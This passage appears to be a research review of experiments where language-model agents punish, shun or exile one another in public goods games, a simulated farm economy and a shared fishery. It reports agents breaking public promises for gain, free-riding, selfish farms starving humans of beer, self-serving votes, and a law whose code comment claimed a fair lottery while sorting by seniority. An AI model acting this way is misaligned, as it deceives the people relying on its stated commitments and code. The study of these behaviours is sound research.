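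Teo ran the game again with different names for the same penalty, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. No name consistently led to higher contributions, and Teo infers that contributions fell because of the penalty's economic cost, not the word used for it. The results don't support this well, because the wording clearly mattered, although its effect didn't follow how harsh the words sound. In the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 points when the prompt said "points" to 10.7 when it said "punishment", a gap more than twice as large as the drop Teo was trying to explain. In the 7-billion-parameter model, agents who could charge each other a "fee" ended up contributing slightly more than agents with no penalty.

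Teo also warns that the measure of who got punished changed with the wording and needs replication. When the software could not read an agent's answer, it recorded a punishment of zero, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

### Fines and the wish to keep points

A fine can change behaviour only if the offender wants to avoid it. Anagnou and Salge call this having a stake, and they say an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. People in these experiments play for money. In the neutral prompt, Teo describes the rules and asks for a number, but never tells the agent to earn as much as it can. The account of earlier rounds that Teo prints lists contributions and earnings but not fines, so an agent may have had to work out from a low total that someone had punished it. It would be surprising if punishment worked on these agents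 as it does on people.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, removed this uncertainty by writing the response to punishment into the agents' instructions. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, met in two groups of four to eat out and split the bill. Each could order a cheap meal or an expensive one that the others would help to pay for. The prompt gave every agent one of four strategies:

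- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and the cheap one ever after.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same and also punishes anyone who fails to punish.

After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen other agent and might adopt the other's strategy. A formula set the probability:

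*probability of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(own score − other's score))*

An agent copies another with an equal score 50 per cent of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead 95 per cent of the time. A fine of 3 points can therefore be enough to make an agent drop its strategy.

When the experimenters fixed the fine at three or six times the cost of imposing it, the reluctant cooperators disappeared and only the two punishing strategies remained. When the model chose both the fine and the cost, the reluctant cooperators took over. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model chose fines too small to outweigh the advantage of the expensive meal. If so, the agents under-enforced by punishing the right people too lightly.

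These results come from six simulations of ten meals each, one for every combination of starting strategies and fines. They show how punishment affects agents that respond to it as instructed, but not whether a model would choose to punish. Cooperation spread more because of the copying formula than because of any judgement by the model. The moralists are still a useful warning about instructions, because they are instructed to punish easy-going cooperators. An easy-going cooperator never orders an expensive meal, but a moralist must punish it for not punishing an agent that does, even when another agent has already punished the offender.

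### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players choose each round between a group whose members can punish and reward one another and a group whose members cannot. Seven agents played 15 rounds. Each point contributed again gained the group 0.6 points, and each point spent on punishment again took 3 points from its target, so the break-even figure is the same 6.7. A reward transferred 1 point from the giver to the receiver, which left the group's total unchanged.

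People in the original experiment ended up almost entirely in the group with sanctions, and they punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. All the models rewarded more than they punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether this means the models don't understand deterrence. It might also be a sensible choice, since rewards destroy nothing.

However, the ratio is a poor guide to how many points agents lost through punishment. An agent earned 40 points a round if nobody contributed or punished. Rewards cancel out across the group, so the average payoff should be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, and any shortfall must come from punishment. The last column of the table gives that shortfall, calculated from the published averages.

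| Model | Rounds spent in the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round | Points lost to punishment per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
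| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o earned the most because it hardly ever punished, although three other models contributed more. GPT-4o-mini gained about 9 points a round from cooperating but lost 7.5 to punishment. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini earned less than a group that contributes nothing and punishes nobody, though the researchers could afford only one run at that setting. Llama's low ratio of punishment to rewards is misleading because it lost a fairly large number of points to punishment but also gave out a great many rewards.

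Llama's punishments may still have been worthwhile if they kept its agents' contributions high. They would have at least broken even if the agents would otherwise have contributed 11.4 points or less. Nobody ran Llama without sanctions for comparison, so this can't be checked. GPT-4o's agents contributed 13.7 points with practically no punishment, which at least shows that some models can cooperate without it.

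The title of the paper refers to the reasoning models, which cooperated less than the others. More than two thirds of o1-mini's contributions were 5 points or fewer. It mostly chose the group without sanctions, once explaining that nothing there could stop it from free-riding. Such a model is a poor enforcer for a different reason than GPT-4o-mini, because it avoids groups where it would have to enforce rules. The researchers ran these experiments between January and March 2025, and companies have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones.

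### Giving, withholding and punishing

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, use a different game, in which agents give to one another directly. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. They meet in pairs every round, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up. The other receives double that amount. No agent meets the same partner again, but donors see how much their partner gave last time, how much that partner's own recipient had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents replace the rest and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

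In one version, a donor could also spend units to take away twice as many from its partner. Giving 1 unit adds 1 to the group's total, while spending 1 on punishment removes 3, so each unit spent on punishment has to lead to 3 extra units of donations to break even. Early punishments do more harm because the lost units could have doubled repeatedly in later rounds.

Of the 2024 models tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.06 per cent. Gemini's agents ended up much poorer with punishment available than without it, GPT-4o's ended up about as rich, and Claude's ended up richer.

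These results are weak evidence that Claude punished wisely, because 0.06 per cent amounts to only about four punishments across all five runs. So few punishments could hardly have made the agents richer by themselves. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt included a reminder that other agents could punish them too. Chance is also a serious possibility, because Claude's results varied widely even without punishment, and in two of the five runs without it cooperation never developed. Vallinder and Hughes' evidence that Gemini over-enforced is stronger, because its agents punished often and its losses were large.

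Claude's agents could discipline one another by giving less, which harmed the group less than punishment did. When a donor withholds 1 unit, the partner loses 2 and the donor keeps 1, so the group loses 1. Taking the same 2 units from the partner through punishment leaves the group 3 worse off. One strategy from Claude's tenth generation started by donating 62 per cent and cut its donation sharply if the partner had given less than 24 per cent in the previous round.

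Withholding can also punish the wrong agent. An agent that gave little last time may have been refusing to reward a free rider, and a donor who sees only that one act will mistake the refusal for selfishness. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record to a single step, cooperation increased less among Claude's agents, and the small improvement among Gemini's disappeared. They suggest that agents may have used the longer record to judge why a partner had given so little, or may just have learned more from it about how generous the whole group was.

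## Refusing to trade with rule-breakers in a simulated economy

An agent can also discipline a rule-breaker by refusing to deal with it. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, agents running on Claude did this mildly by giving less to partners who had given little. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies outright refusal in an economy where AI agents do all the work and humans live on what the agents send them. Farms that send beer to humans have less left to grow with, so competition favours farms that keep everything. Chassang asks whether the other farms can prevent this by refusing to trade with the selfish ones. Strict refusal kept selfish farms out for a while and then failed. A version that relaxes when too few farms share did better, though sharing still declined.

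### The farming game

Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and beer needs both. Each round has three stages:

- **Planting.** A farm chooses between two seeds. Good seeds yield between 1 and 5 units depending on their colour, and rotten ones yield nothing. The best colour differs from farm to farm.
- **Trading.** The program pairs each barley farm with a random hops farm. Each sees a summary of the other's rules and accepts or refuses. If either refuses, the trade fails.
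- **Dividing the beer.** Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

Each simulation has 100 farms and lasts 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms die and new ones replace them. A farm's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to the beer it invested, and the new farm inherits the winner's rules.

Those rules are the farm's constitution, a list of at most ten short principles. The list is the farm's only memory and is part of the prompt for every decision. Its principles might record that red seeds yield the most, which partners to refuse, and how much beer to send to humans.

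The model revises the constitution after every round. There is a 25 per cent chance that it first rewrites one principle from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. It then revises the whole list, with instructions to add new observations and keep existing principles unless it can merge them without losing information. Notes about seeds therefore compete with promises to humans for the same ten places. Chassang compares this to a company whose public-spirited principles slowly give way to growth targets.

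### Four constitutions

Every farm in a simulation starts with the same constitution. Chassang wrote four, all of which warn against rotten seeds:

- Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- Simple enforcers also return half, but refuse any partner that does not commit to returning at least 40 per cent.
- Recursive enforcers add a demand about their partners' partners. They refuse a farm that trades with anyone, and also one that doesn't require its own partners to be selective.
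- Pragmatic enforcers have the same restrictions but can relax them. They return half of their beer if their partner has committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. They also learn what share of all beer went to humans in the previous round. Above 40 per cent, they apply every restriction. Below it, they accept any partner that returns something.

A recursive enforcer refuses to trade with an altruist that gives half of its beer to humans, just because the altruist trades with anyone. Both farms lose their beer and the humans lose their share of it. This looks like plain over-enforcement, and the enforcer resembles the moralists in Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' experiment, who punished cooperators for failing to punish.

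There is a reason to turn away altruists, however. Suppose every farm is a simple enforcer. A farm that drops its refusal rule loses nothing, because there is nobody to refuse and nobody objects. Such farms can multiply by chance, and selfish farms can then live by trading with them. Adding a rule against trading with lax farms leads to the same problem, since nobody checks whether farms keep that rule. The recursive rule solves this because it also tells farms to refuse anyone who breaks it. Turning away an altruist is therefore a loss now that may bring a benefit later, and it is over-enforcement only if the benefit is too small.

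### How many selfish farms are too many

Chassang also built a mathematical model with simpler farms, each with a crop worth 1. A farm decides whether to trade by adding its attitude to the partner to the value of its crop:

*accept if value of crop + attitude to partner ≥ 0*

The attitude is 0 towards an acceptable partner and below −1 towards an unacceptable one. If it is −1.5, the total is −0.5 and the farm refuses. How much a farm shares depends on the weight it gives to humans:

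*share sent to humans = weight on humans ÷ (1 + weight on humans)*

A farm with a weight of 0 sends nothing, one with a weight of 0.25 sends a fifth of its beer, and one with a weight of 1 sends half. The beer left over determines how fast each type of farm spreads:

*expansion = chance of a successful trade × share of beer kept*

Suppose 10 per cent of farms are selfish and the rest are enforcers that send half of their beer to humans. An enforcer meets another enforcer 90 per cent of the time and keeps half of its beer, so its expansion is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A selfish farm keeps everything but can trade only with other selfish farms, so its expansion is 0.1, and the selfish farms die out. If half of the farms are selfish, the enforcers' expansion falls to 0.25 and the selfish farms' rises to 0.5, so the enforcers die out. The tipping point, where the two expand equally, is when a third of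 the farms are selfish. In general, it is (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s), where s is the share that enforcers send to humans, so the more enforcers give, the fewer selfish farms it takes to displace them.

Whether such a population counts as stable depends on the test. The test for deterministic evolutionary stability is whether invaders die out after a single small invasion of a very large population. Altruists and simple enforcers fail this test. Recursive enforcers pass because they refuse to trade with any kind of invader, so a small group of invaders has almost no trading partners.

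Stochastic evolutionary stability describes where a limited population of farms spends its time in the very long run if their rules keep changing at random. Even recursive enforcers fail this test. Chance will sometimes push selfish farms past one third of the population, but enforcers starting from nothing have to pass two thirds to return. With ten farms, a single selfish farm among nine enforcers has a 2.6 per cent chance of eventually taking over, compared with about 0.005 per cent for a single enforcer among nine selfish farms. If changes in both directions are rare and equally likely, the population spends about 512 times as long in the all-selfish state as in the all-enforcer state.

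This result, which Chassang uses to explain why enforcement collapsed in the simulations, can't be the whole explanation. With 100 farms, the same formula gives a single selfish farm about four chances in a billion billion of taking over. For enforcement to collapse within 100 rounds, many farms must weaken their rules at about the same time, which the frequent revisions make possible. Chassang also notes that there are more ways to weaken a promise than to restore it exactly, so real revisions probably favour the selfish side.

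### Relaxing while outnumbered

Pragmatic enforcement removes the disadvantage that generous and choosy agents face when they are in the minority. Coordinated enforcement has a precedent in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), which is about punishers who act together.

In Chassang's mathematical model, pragmatic farms know how common they are. In the numerical calculations, they trade with everyone until they make up half of the population, then only with one another. They send no beer to humans until they reach 85 per cent of the population, then gradually increase the share they send, up to half at 95 per cent. The table shows the results of the expansion formula for strict and pragmatic enforcers with these settings. The last two columns show the average amount of beer per farm that reaches humans.

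| Selfish farms | Expansion, strict enforcer / selfish farm | Expansion, pragmatic enforcer / selfish farm | Beer to humans, strict | Beer to humans, pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |

Pragmatic farms never fall behind selfish ones, but as a result, humans receive less from them than from the same number of strict farms in every row of the table. Humans therefore gain only if pragmatic farms stay dominant for much longer than strict ones. Chassang proves that in a population of pragmatic and selfish farms that very rarely change type, every farm is pragmatic at least half of the time. When pragmatic farms are in the minority, they do exactly as well as selfish farms, so they can become dominant again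 only by chance.

A numerical check with 30 farms added altruists as a third type. When farms rarely changed type (a rate of 0.1 per cent), 99.2 per cent of farms were not selfish under pragmatic enforcement, compared with about 0.5 per cent under strict enforcement. When they changed more often (a rate of 10 per cent), the gap narrowed to 66 per cent compared with 33 to 35 per cent. These figures overstate how well humans do because they include pragmatic farms that are sending nothing to humans at the time.

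### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang ran the farms on three models. The table shows the share of all beer that went to humans over 100 rounds for two of them, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 mini. One GPT-5 mini column covers runs where the program picked which principle to rewrite from all ten places in the constitution, including empty ones, and the other covers runs where it picked only from the principles already there.

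| Starting constitution | Qwen3-8B, ten runs | GPT-5 mini, all ten places, one run | GPT-5 mini, existing principles only, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 16.9% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Simple enforcer | 25.2% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Recursive enforcer | 27.1% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 34.4% | 42.1% | 39.9% |

Ten runs with OpenAI's newer gpt-6-luna gave the same pattern. Both kinds of strict enforcer sent humans similar amounts, well above what altruists sent, and pragmatic enforcers sent significantly more. Simple and recursive enforcers swapped order between the two GPT-5 mini runs, so those runs can't show which is better.

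Sharing declined steadily during the runs, which the averages don't show. In the GPT-5 mini run that rewrote only existing principles, altruism eroded quickly. Sharing stayed higher under recursive enforcement than under simple enforcement until about round 40, then collapsed more steeply. Few farms became completely selfish, and late in the runs many still sent 10 to 20 per cent of their beer to humans. Chassang suggests that recursive enforcers may have delayed the takeover but left only the more selfish invaders alive. Sharing also fell under pragmatic enforcement with all three models. The simulations stop after 100 rounds, so it is unclear whether sharing under pragmatic enforcement would have levelled off or fallen as low as in the other groups.

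Refusals also wasted beer. In the same GPT-5 mini run, the pragmatic farms produced 22 per cent less beer than the altruists, though humans received 62 per cent more. The rule existed to provide for humans, so the refusals may have been worthwhile, but they would count as over-enforcement if the goal were to maximise production. The recursive enforcers are harder to defend in this run, because they produced slightly less beer than the simple enforcers and also sent less of it to humans. Under pragmatic enforcement, the humans' supply rose and fell sharply with waves of refusals, which would matter a great deal to people with no other income. Chassang mentions savings as a possible remedy.

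With Qwen3-8B, pragmatic farms sent humans about twice as much beer as altruists did while producing only 2 per cent less. About 84.8 per cent of their trades succeeded, compared with 86.3 per cent for the altruists. If the pragmatic farms refused so few extra trades, the refusals could hardly have outweighed the advantage of keeping more beer. The reminders to share in the pragmatic constitution may also have helped. Three of its five principles mention humans, compared with one of the altruists' two, so a single rewrite is less likely to remove them all. Each round, pragmatic farms also see how much beer went to humans. Giving altruists the same reminders without the power to refuse trades would show how much of the benefit comes from enforcement.

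### Competition or careless rewriting

Sharing can fade because selfish farms win more new farms, but also because the model keeps rewriting the rules. When the program chose among all ten places, each principle had a 2.5 per cent chance per round of being rewritten from scratch. Even if all farms had grown equally fast, only about 8 per cent of the original promises to humans would have lasted 100 rounds without a rewrite. A rewritten principle could still mention humans, but the model based it on a record of harvests, trades and new farms won.

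*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes in a simpler setting. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. The program replaced bankrupt agents with rewritten copies of the most profitable ones. No agent knew how the market paid. One market charged for every token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote and paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent over 25 rounds. The savings on tokens alone drove the fall, because prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones.

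Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control condition that removed agents at random, regardless of success, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but it is large enough to suggest that rewriting alone can change how agents behave. Comparing the token market with this control shows that selection caused the fall in accuracy. Chassang reports no such control, so it is unclear how much of the decline in sharing came from competition.

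The right remedy depends on what causes the decline. If the cause is competition, shunning selfish farms addresses it, but if the cause is rewriting, protecting the promise to humans from revision would be simpler and would not waste beer.

Rewriting also affected the constitutions unequally when the program chose only among existing principles. At the start, an altruist's promise had a 12.5 per cent chance of being rewritten each round, because altruists had only two principles, while each of a pragmatic farm's five principles had a 5 per cent chance. Chassang acknowledges this bias, but it can't explain the whole advantage of pragmatic farms, because they also did best when every principle faced the same risk.

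### Reading a partner's rules

Shunning works only if farms can tell whom to shun. In the simulations, every farm receives a summary of its partner's written commitments, including the percentage promised to humans and any restrictions on trade. The summary doesn't cover what the partner did with its beer last time. Chassang concedes that outside a simulation, a published constitution may have little influence on an agent's decisions, and that checking those decisions could expose a company's trade secrets.

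*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models easily broke public promises for their own benefit. It tested them in six one-shot games in which every player's intended action was made public before the players chose in private. The experimenters had assigned the promises, so a model might more often keep a promise it had written itself. A farm's constitution also has more influence than an earlier announcement would, because it is part of the prompt when the farm divides its beer.

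Small departures from the rules are the hardest to police. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use machines to make both consumer goods and new machines. If buyers can see exactly how a machine is programmed, they pay less for one that makes too many copies of itself, and the efficient outcome is stable. If they see even a slightly noisy signal of its programming, machines that copy themselves only a little too much spread, because buyers struggle to tell them apart from good ones. The only stable outcome is then that humans consume nothing. Humans still own the firms in this model, so its markets differ from Chassang's farms, but selfishness could spread gradually among the farms in the same way.

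Chassang's constitutions allow it even when everything is visible. Enforcers return half of their beer but accept partners that promise 40 per cent. A farm that promises exactly 40 per cent can trade with all the simple enforcers and has 20 per cent more beer to invest than they do. The mathematical model can't capture this slide because its only farms that share less than the enforcers are selfish ones that share nothing.

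Recursive rules need even more information because they judge a farm by how it chooses its partners. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes a similar problem in models of reputation. When individuals judge others partly by whom they dealt with, using private and unreliable observations, the population can split into groups that barely cooperate. The paper finds that replacing the good-or-bad labels of earlier models with graded opinions can help. Farms might therefore waste less beer if they traded less with a doubtful partner instead of cutting it off completely.

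Agents could also be allowed to read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models write programs that played on their behalf and could inspect the opponent's program first. The program determines the action, so an agent can't commit to one action in its code and then take another. But the code may be hard to understand. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable.

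Agents may not need to read one another's rules if they can see that an enforcement institution exists. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) modelled a public goods game in which players could fund a shared institution to punish free riders. When players could see whether the institution existed, the result was a stable mixture of supporters who funded it and opportunists who contributed only where it existed. With the paper's standard settings and groups of five, the formula implies that about 23 per cent of players support the institution and 73 per cent of groups have one. When players couldn't see whether one existed, institutions that punished contributors could undermine cooperation.

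### The threshold as a weak point

Pragmatic enforcement depends on numbers that someone has to choose. In the mathematical model, if pragmatic farms share half their beer when things go well, Chassang's proof requires them to send nothing until at least two thirds of all farms are pragmatic. Selfish farms could outgrow them if they started earlier, while waiting too long would make humans go without beer when sharing was already safe. A designer would need to know how much farms share, how many are selfish and how quickly rules change, and all of these may shift over time.

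The written constitution uses a different signal, the share of beer that humans received in the previous round, with a cutoff of 40 per cent. Chassang chose that cutoff and tried only one pragmatic constitution, so the results don't show how much the outcome depends on the cutoff. They also can't show which of the constitution's features helped, because it relaxes the trading rules and the sharing rule at once.

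Selfish agents can also exploit a cutoff. Once the average falls below 40 per cent, pragmatic farms accept partners that return as little as 10 per cent, so farms can stop enforcement by sending less beer until the average drops that low. The farms in the simulation knew about the cutoff only if it was in their own constitution, and they had no way to plan together. More capable agents might discover the cutoff and coordinate to exploit it. An enforcer that relaxes under pressure could therefore be easier to defeat than one that never does, and random changes to the rules don't test for that.

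Chassang answers that an unbending enforcer also loses, because it goes out of business and can no longer enforce anything. This argument is persuasive where survival depends on growth, as it does on these farms. It is weaker where a human owner can keep an honest agent running at a loss, or where an agent can produce everything alone and is unaffected when others refuse to trade with it.

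## AI agents that write and vote on laws for a shared fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta had groups of five AI agents share a fishery and write their own laws, whereas Chassang's farms started from constitutions written by a researcher. The agents could pass laws that limited catches, moved savings between members or removed a member from the group. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws finished the game without anyone starving more often than groups that couldn't. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the agents proposed many laws to remove someone but rejected almost all of them, and nearly every group ended in starvation or with an empty lake.

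### A lake that can run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying simulation, GovSim. Its five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely but will eventually empty the lake if it keeps taking more. The agents can talk but can't impose binding rules on one another. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested in 2024, kept the fishery and two similar resources going for 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and many other models exhausted the resource in the first month. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results.

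Rehm's version, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds hunger and laws. Each agent needs 7 units of fish in each of 12 rounds. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if these run out it starves and leaves the game for good. The stock of fish follows this equation:

*stock next round = min(capacity next round, 2 × max(0, stock − total catch))*

A full lake can therefore give up half of its capacity every round and fill up again. Rehm created three levels of scarcity by changing the capacity:

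- **Abundance.** Capacity stays at 100, so the lake yields 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35.
- **Duress.** Capacity falls to 65 over the first few rounds, and the yield falls to 32.5. The group can all survive if it saves some of the early surplus.
- **Fatal scarcity.** Capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, which feeds four agents. To keep all five, the group needs savings to make up the difference.

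### From proposal to law

After fishing each round, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose one law, written as a short program. Software tests each program on a copy of the fishery and returns faulty ones to the agents that wrote them for up to two repairs. Voters see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of what it changed in the test, including the name of any agent it removed, but they don't see the code. If a majority approves, the program runs at the start of every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

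Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model was run five times per condition, so each row of the table covers 40 runs. The last three rows are versions of fatal scarcity with one change each: the models reason at length before acting, one agent can pass laws without a vote, or the group starts with 100 units in a shared treasury.

| Condition | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving | Average number of agents left after 12 rounds |
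|---|---|---|
| Abundance, no laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundance, laws | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Duress, no laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Duress, laws | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Fatal scarcity, no laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal scarcity, laws | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Fatal scarcity, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Fatal scarcity, dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Fatal scarcity, laws and treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

The gain under abundance is suggestive at best. Its p-value was .035 before correction for the six comparisons Rehm made, and .211 after. Laws made no clear difference under duress or fatal scarcity.

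The middle column doesn't count an agent as starving if the group removes it. A run is therefore a success if four agents exile one another and the fifth lives to the end, but a failure if one agent starves and the other four survive. As a check, the last column shows that hardly more agents stayed in the game under the dictator, which scored 15 per cent, than under ordinary voting.

### Voting down exile

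In the ordinary voting runs, agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and passed about a quarter of them. They passed 35.4 per cent of the laws that limited catches and 23.4 per cent of those that shared out savings. Laws whose trial run removed a named member made up 16.9 per cent of all proposals, but agents passed only 1.6 per cent of these laws.

That last figure combines all three levels of scarcity. Under abundance, the voters were right to refuse, since removing someone saves nobody. The argument that the refusals were a mistake depends on fatal scarcity, where agents passed 2 of the 118 proposed laws that would have removed agents. Of those 118, 91 would have removed two or more at once. A full lake of 56 units can feed four agents, so a group that acts early needs to lose only one member. If the stock has already dropped to 28, the lake can feed only two without shrinking further, and a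 larger removal may be necessary. Some of the rejected laws may therefore have been too harsh, but the agents also rejected 26 of the 27 that would have removed just one member.

Self-interest explains part of this. Almost all the removal laws used a general test, such as time in the group, to decide whom to remove, and the agents that wrote them learned from the trial run whom the test had selected. Under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, these agents voted for their own law 66 per cent of the time when it selected only others and 19 per cent when it selected them. But agents that a law would have spared voted for it only 18 per cent of the time, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

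An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the only law that passed and removed several members. The law removed four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program sorted agents by how long they had been in the game. That run was the only one of the 40 that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

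### The same removal, now or later

Some removal laws did better because they took effect only under conditions that hadn't yet arisen. The trial run removed nobody, so there was no agent to name on the ballot. To test whether this made the difference, Rehm edited one such law from the games into two versions. The first removed an agent immediately and named it on the ballot. The second would remove an agent only if the stock fell to 10. The models approved the first version 8 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent.

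These versions differ in both timing and naming. A follow-up varied the two separately:

| When the removal happens | Ballot names the agent | Ballot doesn't name the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9% | 15% |
| Only if the stock falls to 10 | 33% | 55% |

Timing mattered more, which is partly reasonable because a removal that depends on a future crisis may never happen, and a voter can support it as a precaution while opposing an immediate one. Naming the agent at risk mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. It cut approval of the voter's own deferred removal from 54 to 15 per cent, but approval of another agent's deferred removal fell only from 56 to 51 per cent. The unnamed ballots still included figures from which a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk.

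In about two thirds of the deferred votes in the first test, the voters mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it. But the version they preferred could hardly have saved anyone unless the agents had savings, because it would remove the fifth agent when only 10 fish were left and the other four needed 28.

### A treasury, a dictator and due process

With the treasury, groups could succeed without exiling anyone. Under fatal scarcity, the lake falls 7 units a round short of feeding five agents, so the treasury's 100 units can cover the gap for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute those units. All five members survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs, but five of the eight models never succeeded, even though the treasury held enough for everyone.

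Extended reasoning also produced 11 successful runs, but the agents removed members in every one. Models that reasoned at length passed 62 per cent of all their proposals, compared with 24 per cent for those that did not, and were more likely to pass laws removing members.

Dictators enacted all 32 of the removal laws proposed under them, and the software did not let them remove themselves. Their success rate was 15 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent under voting, but the difference could be due to chance. Dictatorships also passed slightly fewer laws per run, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of abolishing the vote. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested elected leaders in another version of GovSim. The leader's agenda guided the group, but each agent was free to choose its own catch. Groups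 with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without them. The two fisheries differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the result shows that leaders can help a group conserve fish without any power to punish.

In a separate test with 5,760 votes, Rehm used one fixed removal law and added short notes to the prompt. Without a note, the models approved removing another agent half the time, far more often than in the games. This law removed only one agent, and under fatal scarcity Rehm stated explicitly in the prompt that the lake could feed four agents but not five. The models may therefore have refused some removals in the games because the proposals were unclear or excessive.

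Approval of the law fell from 50 to 22.5 per cent with a note that required due process, meaning a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning before any removal. It fell only to 39.6 per cent with a note that the removed agent would not survive for long. Rehm concludes that procedure deterred the models more than a peer's death did. But the law broke the due-process rule, so any agent that took that note as binding had to vote no, while the note about death left the choice open. The result is closer to the strict rule-following in the mock court than to a measure of how much the models care about one another.

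### Is exile the right standard?

If group survival is the standard, these governors under-enforced, because they refused to use exile in the one situation where it could have saved most of them. But exile here is only loosely comparable to punishment. The agents facing it had usually done nothing wrong, and the group wanted them gone because it had too many members to feed. Exile in the fishery also doesn't require an accusation, unlike removal after reports by other agents.

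Someone who judges acts only by their results would rather lose one agent than five. Others think a group may not expel an innocent member to save the rest, or may do so only with that member's consent or by a fair lottery. A voter who holds one of these views hasn't misunderstood the fishery. In every version of the test with notes, the models reported a moral concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots, including many in favour of removal.

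However, it is hard to conclude that the models hold a settled moral view. Under fatal scarcity, they accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time without a note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with a note about self-interest. The duty note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so the 91 per cent figure overstates the effect of appealing to duty alone.

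Besides refusing to exile, the agents under duress also failed to save early, which could have let all five survive. Groups with laws did no better at this than groups without them. Penalties for overfishing and laws that build up savings would have helped the group survive without sacrificing anyone.

### Laws that keep running

A person who enforces a rule can notice that a case is unusual. GovSim-SelfGovern's laws run automatically, so the agents can notice problems only when they vote on a law or later debate repealing it. One group running on Qwen 3.5 122B passed a law by five votes to none. The law's trial run showed all five members still in the game, but two rounds later it removed four of them.

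The law recalculated membership every round and kept only agents whose permitted catch plus savings came to at least 7 units. It also limited each agent's catch to an equal share of the stock. If five agents with no savings share 30 fish, for example, each may catch only 6, so all five fail the test, although the lake could feed two of them without its stock shrinking. The rule the voters approved looked reasonable for a lake with plenty of fish, but the program applied it when fish were scarce. The run counted as a success by Rehm's measure because nobody starved.

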